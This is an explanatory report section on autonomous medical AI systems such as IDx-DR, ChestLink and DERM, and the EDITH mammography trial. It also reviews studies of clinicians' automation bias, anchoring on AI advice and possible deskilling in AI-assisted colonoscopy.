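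The UK trial of AI in breast cancer screening started later than planned. BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* (February 2025) said that five AI systems would go on trial from April 2025, but recruitment began in November 2026 at the first site, Cambridge University Hospitals, according to The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026). In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start but warned that the trial would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

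EDITH's main results will not show whether fewer human readings are safe. Its primary measures are the detection rate and the recall rate, which the researchers will analyse before they have counted interval cancers. Women in Britain are invited for screening every three years, so missed cancers have longer to appear between screenings than in Sweden. The registry entry lists the last enrolment for November 2028 and the final analysis after more than three years of follow-up or a second round of screening. On that timetable, complete interval-cancer results are unlikely before late 2031. The health service could therefore face pressure to adopt AI based on a higher detection rate, years before the safety data are available.

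### What screening programmes allow

A screening programme's rules can be stricter than the device's approval. Vara MG's European safety certificate covers sorting examinations and labelling some as normal, but the German guideline that Eisemann and colleagues describe still requires two radiologists to read each examination. AI can therefore influence how closely they look, but it cannot replace either of them. The researchers want new guidelines to define when AI-supported reading could replace human double reading.

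In Britain, two people read each scan in routine screening. In the EDITH trial, AI may replace the second reader or determine whether one is used, but at least one person must look at every image. 张 (2026) reports for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, that the National Health Service will change its procedure only if AI-supported reading proves as safe and effective as the current procedure. In Sweden's MASAI trial, a single radiologist could read low-risk scans, and Gommers and colleagues concluded that programmes could consider adopting the method. In a statement quoted by AJMC, Jessie Gommers said the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads.

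None of these arrangements lets AI clear a mammogram alone. The same health service had approved that step for Pap smears by 2011, after a trial in which people read the slides that the machine would have cleared. A comparable test for mammography would also have to count interval cancers, because a radiologist can miss the same faint tumour as the software. Letting AI clear scans alone would be a bigger change in the United States, where it would usually remove the only human reader.

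Even good interval-cancer results may not apply to the software a clinic uses later. Vara MG went through ten updates during PRAIM, including three to its AI models. The X-ray machine also affects how well AI performs. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* examined 22,673 screenings on equipment from Siemens, Philips and GE and found considerable differences. EDITH's researchers plan to test each AI system on images from different manufacturers' machines, and to develop a method for monitoring the software if the health service adopts it nationally.

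## Autonomous eye screening: a diagnosis with no doctor reading the image

Mammography software still needs a radiologist, but since April 2018 American clinics have been able to check people with diabetes for eye disease without a doctor looking at the images. They use a program called IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore. Its developers call it the first autonomous AI diagnostic system the FDA authorised in any field of medicine, although AutoPap had been allowed to clear Pap smears without a human reader since 1998.

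Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is easiest to treat early. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that it causes more than 24,000 people in the United States to lose vision each year, yet fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should. Michael Abràmoff, an ophthalmologist, founded the company IDx to offer testing for retinopathy at the clinics that already treat people for diabetes.

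A clinic staff member takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. One algorithm checks within seconds whether the images are sharp, well lit and correctly framed. After three failed attempts, the staff member dilates the patient's pupils with drops and can try three more times. Other algorithms then detect particular signs of disease, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and a final one combines their outputs into a single result. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, that result is either to refer the patient to an eye care professional or to rescreen in 12 months.

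### The pivotal trial

Between January and July 2017, IDx tested the system at ten primary-care clinics on 900 adults who had no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. IDx paid for the trial, but a separate contractor locked the software before it began and kept the results from the company until it ended.

For a demanding comparison, professional photographers took wider, three-dimensional images of the same patients' eyes through dilated pupils, and scans showing the thickness of the retina. Three experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs without knowing the software's results, and the majority decided. The software had to detect "more than mild" retinopathy or macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina. The table shows the results for the 852 people whose images the centre could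 grade.

| Software's result | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Refer | 173 | 65 |
| Rescreen in 12 months | 25 | 556 |
| Images too poor to grade | 10 | 23 |

Among people whose images could be graded, the software detected 87.2% of those with disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. These published figures differ slightly from the raw counts because the researchers adjusted them statistically, mainly to account for the extra high-risk patients they had recruited. The software flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening retinopathy or swelling.

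IDx and the FDA had agreed in advance on targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The system exceeded both, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could be below the target. The formal test only required the trial to rule out sensitivity below 75% and specificity below 77.5%. Another 40 participants had no usable grade from the reading centre, and if the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. Ophthalmologists also miss disease when they examine patients directly. In three earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, they detected 33%, 34% and 73% of it by the same standard.

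### What the FDA authorised

The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, limits the system to one camera model and to adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. The company had to provide a training programme and a protocol specifying which software changes would need a new submission to the FDA.

The FDA also specified that clinics must refer patients immediately if the software finds disease, and retest or refer them if it cannot give a result. If the clinics in the trial had referred everyone with ungradable images, 183 of the 208 people with disease, or 88%, would have gone to a specialist. Unnecessary referrals among the 644 healthy people would have risen from 65 to 88. An eye specialist examines every patient who is referred, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit but not directly to treatment.

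Wrong negatives are more serious, and they were fairly common. Of the 581 people who got a negative result and were advised to return in a year, 25 had disease, or about one in 23. That is far above the one in 480 estimated for the Pap smears that FocalPoint cleared, though the share would be lower in an ordinary clinic, which has fewer high-risk patients. The FDA accepted the risk partly because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so the next screening offers another chance to find it. The agency also expected some of these patients to see an eye specialist anyway.

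The system checks for only one disease, which made it easier to test but means it can miss other diseases visible in the same photograph. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not refer six of them, though a specialist looking at the images might have. The FDA therefore required a warning that people with diabetes still need separate glaucoma checks.

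### The maker accepts liability

A primary-care doctor who cannot interpret a retinal photograph has good reason to worry about being blamed for the software's mistakes. In *4 essentials to develop a successful health care AI solution*, Robeznieks reports Abràmoff's answer that such doctors are in effect outsourcing the decision, so the AI's creator should be liable for it. IDx bought insurance to cover injuries to patients, according to Imaging Technology News.

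The American Medical Association adopted the same principle in 2019. Its *Augmented intelligence in health care* (2019) states that developers of autonomous systems "must accept this liability with measures such as maintaining appropriate medical liability insurance". IDx, later renamed Digital Diagnostics, welcomed the policy. In its *The AMA paves the way for AI innovation with new policy recommendations*, Abràmoff said it was important for developers to assume "accountability and liability for the system output", which the company had been "advocating for and practicing for years".

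This makes liability a condition of autonomy for the medical profession but not for the FDA, whose list of requirements for this type of device does not mention it. The association's policy is not law, and it covers only harm that comes directly from system failure or misdiagnosis, so a clinic that forgot to pass on a referral would presumably still be responsible. Saenz, Harned and colleagues (2023), including Abràmoff, add in *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* that developers may negotiate a cap on what they owe a hospital. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, calls the manufacturer's acceptance of liability "innovative but exceptional".

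The association has not come to support autonomous AI in general. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution by a private-practice physician, reprints the association's policies. One reaffirms the liability rule, and another states that, with few exceptions, "there generally should be a qualified human in the loop" for medical decisions. The two policies are compatible as long as systems like IDx-DR remain exceptions.

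### A separate payment

Sedasys had failed largely because hospitals could not bill separately for it. IDx-DR got its own billing code, 92229, and Medicare set a national payment for it, the first for an autonomous AI system. Abràmoff, Roehrenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, propose a way to calculate a fair price. Suppose an insurer pays *v* for each specialist examination, and a share *c* of the patients who need one actually have it. With *n* patients, the insurer spends *v·c·n*. If AI can test all of them, the insurer can pay

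*v·c*

per test without spending more in total. If a specialist examination costs $100 and half of patients have one, the AI test would be worth at least $50. The formula leaves out the specialist visits that the tests generate, which could be substantial, since the software referred 29% of the people to whom it gave a result in the trial.

Payment has not led to widespread use. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis in which fewer than 5% of American patients with diabetes had AI-based screening between 2019 and 2023. The maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system. Its competitors include EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020, and AEYE-DS. In August 2026, the developers of AEYE-DS published three trials with over 1,200 patients in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne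 and colleagues, 2026).

### Do more patients get care?

A randomised trial called ACCESS found that autonomous AI increased both screening and follow-up among young people with diabetes (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*). *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that every patient offered the AI test completed screening. This is a large benefit but not a surprising one, because patients can have the test at an appointment they are already attending. Screening helps patients only if those with disease then go to a specialist.

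Another randomised trial, RAIDERS, tested whether people are more likely to go to a referral appointment if they get their result sooner. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes how researchers in Rwanda used AI to screen 827 people and identified 275 who needed a referral. Some of the 275 got their result immediately, and the others only after a person had graded the images. In the first group 51.5% went to the appointment, compared with 39.6% in the second (P = 0.048).

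On these figures, a less accurate machine could do more good than a perfect human reader. If software detects 87% of disease and 51.5% of the patients it refers attend, about 45 of every 100 people with disease reach a specialist. A human reader who misses nothing but takes longer would get about 40 there. This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines an American accuracy figure with Rwandan attendance rates, and the difference in attendance was barely statistically significant. A clinic that could get a human reading while the patient waited would lose nothing by using a human reader.

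In a smaller, non-randomised American study, 35.5% of patients screened with IDx-DR had a follow-up visit within three months, compared with 12% of a control group. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* classifies the software in that study as an assistant to human graders, so the study is weaker evidence for removing the graders.

### ChestLink: normal chest X-rays

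IDx-DR mainly tests people who might otherwise go untested. Two European systems took over cases that a specialist would usually have seen, so it matters more how their accuracy compares with the specialist's.

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, identifies chest X-rays with no abnormalities and issues the final report without a radiologist. Radiologists read the rest. In 2022 ChestLink received a CE mark, which certifies that a product meets European Union law. It is in class IIb, the second-highest risk class for medical devices. *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink* (Fischer, 2022) reports the company's estimate that the software could automate 15% to 40% of a department's daily reporting. In Startup Reporter's *ChestLink AI Will See You Now*, Oxipit's chief executive put the average at 30% and said the company had kept the share low so that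 the software would report only the clearest cases.

According to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*, Oxipit first runs a clinic's own X-rays through the software to find out how many it can confidently classify as normal. The company then evaluates the software at the clinic before letting it report alone.

Most of the evidence about missed disease comes from the software's maker, Oxipit. AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI* reports the company's claim of 99% sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors in more than 500,000 X-rays at pilot sites. In 2026 Oxipit said the software could identify normal X-rays with 99.9% sensitivity. Read literally, that is the share of normal X-rays it recognises, but patients' safety depends on the share of abnormal X-rays it does not clear.

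ChestLink would miss ten times as many abnormal X-rays if it caught 99% of them rather than 99.9%. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 X-rays, 600 of them abnormal, and ChestLink reports 300 as normal. Six of those 300 reports would be wrong if it caught 99% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with fewer than one on average at 99.9%. Some errors might be harmless, such as a missed old scar, but a patient with a missed tumour would have a final report saying the X-ray was normal and might have no repeat test scheduled.

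Sectra, a medical imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* recommends the autonomous version for hospitals that already use a semi-autonomous one.

### DERM: suspected skin cancer

DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, analyses images of moles and other skin lesions. In Britain, family doctors refer patients with suspicious lesions to an urgent cancer service, and DERM can discharge some of them without a dermatologist's review. In February 2025, the company announced that DERM had received a CE mark in class III, the highest risk class. Skin Analytics says DERM can discharge up to 40% of urgent referrals.

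Skin Analytics reports that monitoring of DERM in use showed it finds 98% of cancers, and the company's *DERM makes medical history as world’s first autonomous skin cancer detection system* claims 99.8% accuracy in ruling cancer out. Both figures can be right, because the first concerns patients with cancer and the second probably concerns patients whom DERM clears, most of whom never had cancer. A poster by company staff, *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, reports sensitivities between 94.6% and 98.1% for different kinds of cancer and precancer.

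By June 2026 DERM had assessed more than 230,000 National Health Service patients and detected more than 20,000 cancers. If it detected 98% of the cancers present, it missed about 400, although human reviewers may have caught some of those. The true number is hard to establish because patients whom DERM discharges do not normally have a biopsy. A missed cancer is counted only if somebody diagnoses it later, much like an interval cancer in breast screening.

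The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments and technology, conditionally recommended DERM in May 2025. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* explains that hospitals may use it for three years while researchers gather more evidence on whether it works and is worth the cost.

Hospitals can also pay an extra £17 to have a Skin Analytics dermatologist review a case, according to NICE's *The technologies*. If 99.8% of the patients whom DERM clears are free of cancer, one in 500 is not, and reviewing all 500 would cost £8,500. A dermatologist who caught 80% of the missed cancers would find one for about every £10,600 spent, not counting the cost of false alarms. Hospitals get a discount if they share biopsy results with Skin Analytics. These results help the company check DERM's decisions, but mainly for the patients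 DERM did not discharge.

DERM's use is growing before NICE's three-year evidence period ends. In June 2026 Skin Analytics launched DERM Zero, which makes the same kind of decision from ordinary smartphone photographs (Skin Analytics, 2026). In October, less than halfway through the evidence period, the health service's South East region began introducing DERM. The company called this the largest deployment of autonomous medical AI in the service's history.

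## Experiments: do clinicians catch the machine's errors and keep their skill?

IDx-DR and DERM act without a reviewer for some patients, but most medical AI is still used on the assumption that a clinician will notice its errors. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns in a brief that this assumption "does not always hold true". Researchers can test it by giving clinicians wrong advice and measuring how often they follow it.

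Goddard and colleagues reviewed the early experiments in 2012 and proposed measuring automation bias by counting "negative consultations", in which a clinician changes a right answer to match the computer's wrong one. This leaves out cases that the clinician would have got wrong anyway. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rates in that review ranged from 6% to 11%. It also cites a pooled estimate that wrong advice from decision support software makes an incorrect decision 26% more likely. Most of the early studies involved simple choices, such as whether to prescribe a drug, and few involved images.

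### Commission errors: following wrong advice

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, considers a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experiment of this kind. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the AI was fictitious. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

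| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares good advice with bad advice and has no baseline without AI, so part of the gap may be due to correct suggestions helping radiologists. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that included such a baseline. Correct advice made an accurate decision much more likely, and wrong advice lowered accuracy below the baseline.

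People may defer to any confident adviser. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from what they thought was either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the original recommendations, and the other half got a version in which the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six. Doctors with the original advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After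 adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively.

These averages include the three cases where both groups received sound advice. If the harm fell only on the other three, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points in each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

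Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI system that made its own mistakes. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts first worked without the AI, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with its estimate on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

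The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for one common test. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts crossed that threshold to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 (7% of all estimates) were negative consultations, in which a correct answer became wrong. By this measure, following the AI did slightly more harm than good, although the experts' estimates were closer to the true percentages on average. The 7% understates how often wrong advice changed the experts' answers, because the 560 estimates include those where the AI was right. But nobody repeated the task without AI, and some experts might have changed their answers anyway.

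A person can also move part of the way towards the machine's answer, which psychologists call anchoring. Rosbach and colleagues modelled the final estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − *ω*) × own estimate + *ω* × AI's estimate

They found that experts gave the AI's estimate a weight *ω* of about 0.44. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would settle on about 29%, crossing the threshold without accepting the AI's figure.

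These experts moved towards the AI's estimate when it was better than their own, which is sensible, but they also did so, less strongly, when it was worse. Time pressure raised the weight they gave the AI from 0.41 to 0.48. Negative consultations were no more common under the countdown, but their average error was 28 percentage points instead of 19. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

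Commission errors also affect patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The clinicians caught about three-quarters of the errors, close to the 80% assumed for a fairly good reviewer in the earlier arithmetic.

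### Omission errors: missing what the machine missed

Omission errors are harder for reviewers to avoid because the software gives them no advice to question. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, their median sensitivity was 39%, against 71% when they read the same cases unaided. Eye tracking showed a change in how they looked at the images only when the prompts were wrong. The study was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but its result agrees with the earlier finding that radiologists report fewer lesions when computer-aided detection has not marked them.

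A doctor who sees one alert at a time cannot calculate how often a model misses cases or raises false alarms. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anybody had evaluated it independently. When researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays, they found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

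### Why rare errors may be harder to catch

The advice was wrong in 30% of the test cases in the Dratsch experiment, and in half of the cases given to the Pakistani doctors who received flawed advice. Sánchez warns that experiments with error rates this high cannot show how large the effect is in routine work. With a more accurate machine, patients would suffer fewer errors in total, but reviewers might miss a larger share of the errors the machine still made.

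Suppose a reviewer notices something that casts doubt on the machine's output. Let *L* be how many times more likely the reviewer is to notice this when the machine is wrong than when it is right. If the machine's error rate is *e*, the odds that it is wrong this time are

*L·e* / (1 − *e*)

If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting the output do equal harm, the reviewer should override only when these odds exceed 1. That requires

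*L* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

| Machine's error rate | Minimum *L* that justifies an override |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 0.5% | 199 |

A doubt strong enough to justify an override in the Dratsch experiment would be far too weak to justify one if the machine erred only once in 200 cases, because most such doubts would be false alarms. Even a rational reviewer would therefore accept a larger share of that machine's errors. If accepting an error does *k* times as much harm as a wrongful override, the minimum *L* that justifies an override is *k* times smaller, so reviewers should act on weaker signs when accepting an error could be fatal.

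Real reviewers are also worse at spotting things that rarely appear, as the studies of rare cancers showed. People in an experiment encounter an error every few minutes and may be on guard for trick cases. But no patient depends on their answers, so they may take less care than they would at work.

Measuring the effect directly would require many more readings. With one error in 200 cases, each radiologist would have to read 2,400 mammograms to encounter the 12 errors that the Dratsch experiment included in 40, and 27 radiologists would have to read about 65,000 in total. None of the nine main studies that Sánchez appraised attempted this.

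### When clinicians reject good advice

*Who Goes First?* (2022) notes that most earlier studies of medical imaging found that AI improved people's performance. Some also found that participants followed wrong advice or ignored the AI altogether.

In colonoscopy, the benefit of AI can be large. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the share with at least one detected adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. But the benefit may fade during the day. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analyses 1,700 procedures in Montreal. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three patients of the day and 39.9% of later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40% throughout the day.

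These studies compare clinicians who have AI with clinicians who do not. Outperforming AI alone is harder for clinicians with AI than outperforming clinicians without it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those with conventional resources only, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked it poor questions, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

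Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), used the same cases to test whether a better workflow would help. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to compare its analysis with the clinician's, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. Of the 70 clinicians, 43 wrote their own answers before seeing the AI's, and 27 saw the AI's first.

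| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources only | 75% |
| Clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both workflows were significantly better than conventional resources. Neither differed significantly from AI alone, so the trial provides no evidence that the clinicians added anything to the AI's answers. The participants had used AI more than those in the earlier trial, which may explain some of the improvement. When clinicians answered first, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. The researchers inserted no errors, so the trial provides little evidence about how well clinicians resist bad advice.

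A clinician and an AI may do better together if developers design the AI around the clinician's weaknesses. Everett and colleagues cite 2020 work by Wilder and colleagues, who trained a model to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The training aimed to make the model most accurate where pathologists were weakest, and to have it learn when to defer to a pathologist.

Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied more than 100,000 scans that nearly 400 radiologists read in everyday practice while a hospital system introduced AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned how reliable the AI was, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. The number of scans each radiologist read per month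 nearly doubled, which would fit the second explanation, but patient mortality did not change.

Radiologists also differed greatly in how many of the flagged clots they rejected, from half to almost none. Sometimes a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged. In 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days of such a diagnosis, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. Some of these diagnoses were probably wrong, although treatment might have dissolved a real clot before the follow-up scan.

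### What the remedies achieved

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who recorded their own opinion before seeing the AI's did no better overall than those who saw the AI's first, and they scored 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Deciding first should make clinicians less open to the AI's influence, but the AI was usually right, so those who stuck to their own opinions tended to lose points. The order might have helped if the AI had often been wrong.

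When clinicians decided first, they also influenced the AI. They pasted in their answers with the case, and the AI tended to repeat them despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, and 3% when the AI went first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested eight models and found that a clinician's stated reasoning could make the models' later advice better or worse. A safer design would make the AI commit to an answer before it receives the clinician's.

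Software can explain its answer by highlighting the part of an image that influenced it or by giving reasons in words. Sánchez warns that explanations produced after the fact only approximate the software's calculation and may raise trust without helping clinicians tell right answers from wrong ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias. The pathology experts saw an explanation and a display of the cells the AI had detected, but still made 38 negative consultations. Nobody worked with the AI's estimate alone, so that experiment cannot show whether the explanations helped.

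**Warnings.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial with 72 physicians who had training in AI. All received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with serious errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light based on three other language models' ratings of each recommendation's accuracy. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The gain is about half the size of the loss caused by flawed advice in the Pakistani trial, though the two trials are not strictly comparable. The errors were artificial, so the other models may have detected them more easily than mistakes that language models tend to share.

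**Training and accountability.** The Pakistani doctors' course did not prevent automation bias. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. *Check the box!* describes more encouraging results from flight simulators. Participants did better if the researchers had told them about automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system's output. Making people responsible for their accuracy also helped. Adding a second crew member did not, which is a concern for hospitals that plan to catch AI errors by adding another reviewer.

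**Seeded test cases.** A hospital could make reviewers encounter errors more often by inserting known AI errors into ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues inserted cancers into a screening service. If a machine errs in 0.5% of cases and the hospital seeds errors into another 2%, the minimum *L* for an override falls from 199 to 39. Reviewers would catch more real errors but also wrongly override more correct outputs. None of the trials above tested seeding AI errors in this way.

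### Deskilling: the Polish colonoscopy study

All these experiments tested how clinicians use the skills they already have. Regular use of AI might also erode those skills.

A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Doctors remove adenomas during the procedure, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible polyps on the screen. The AI was used only on some dates, so the same doctors continued to do some colonoscopies without it.

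The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. The study cannot show whether the doctors had merely got used to waiting for prompts or had lost the ability to recognise adenomas. They might recover more quickly in the first case.

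The study was also observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and they had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the endoscope, which is when they search the bowel.

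After AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the procedures that used it, still below the 28.4% they had achieved alone beforehand. Exposure to AI may have weakened their skills by more than its help could make up for. The lower rate is also another reason for caution, because if the later patients simply had fewer adenomas, rates would have fallen with and without AI, even if no doctor had lost any skill.

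The fall also differed by sex, at 15.1 points among the five female doctors and 2.9 points among the 14 male doctors, and the smaller fall could be due to chance. Two centres with higher initial rates had the largest falls, which might mean that their earlier results had been unusually good. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per procedure barely changed.

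### Replies and a second trial

Omer Ahmad of University College London, in a comment quoted by Scimex, called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) preferred the term "skill reallocation", since a doctor who can rely on AI to watch each frame may put more effort into exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They argued that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommended practising regularly with the AI off and measuring performance separately with and without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied to this and other letters that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that better trials were needed.

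*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports a prospective trial with 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The main measure was how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. After adjustment for differences between patients, the first and last rates were almost the same (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). AI helped these doctors while they used it, but they neither learned from it nor clearly lost skill. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a September 2026 review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent.

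Both studies may be right. The Polish study counted adenomas of any size, so it could have detected a loss confined to very small growths, which the later trial's measure would exclude. Deskilling in colonoscopy remains plausible but unproven.

### Why skill matters more when review is rare

If the Polish result is real, trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues point out that doctors in the comparison groups may already have lost skill through exposure to AI. They cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose exposure costs doctors 6.0 points and AI adds 8.1 points whenever it is on. If a hospital uses AI in a share *s* of its colonoscopies, its overall detection rate changes by

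8.1*s* − 6.0

percentage points. The hospital gains only if it uses AI in more than about 74% of procedures. Even if AI is always on, the gain is only 2.1 points, and the hospital's doctors perform worse than before whenever the system fails.

Those doctors still did almost half of their later colonoscopies without AI. A person who checks only 1% of a machine's outputs gets far less practice. Gitau (2026) similarly argues in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that if software takes over the routine work of examining bone marrow, pathologists may lose the trained eye they need to recognise its mistakes. Bainbridge had expected the problem to get worse once the people monitoring a system had never done its job by hand.

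Deskilling can also hide a decline in the machine's accuracy. If the machine errs in a share *e* of cases and reviewers detect a share *d* of those errors, they report errors in a share *e·d* of the cases they check. For example, if the machine errs in 0.5% of cases and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, they report errors in 0.4% of cases. If the machine's error rate later doubles to 1% and reviewers catch only 40% of the errors, they still report errors in 0.4% of cases. The hospital would see a stable reported error rate even though undetected errors had risen sixfold, from 0.1% to 0.6% of cases.

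Seeded errors would expose this change, because the hospital knows how many it inserted and can calculate *d*. Regular practice without AI might prevent it, but that takes clinicians' time, and hospitals often reduce review to save that time.

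## Laws that rely on a human reviewer

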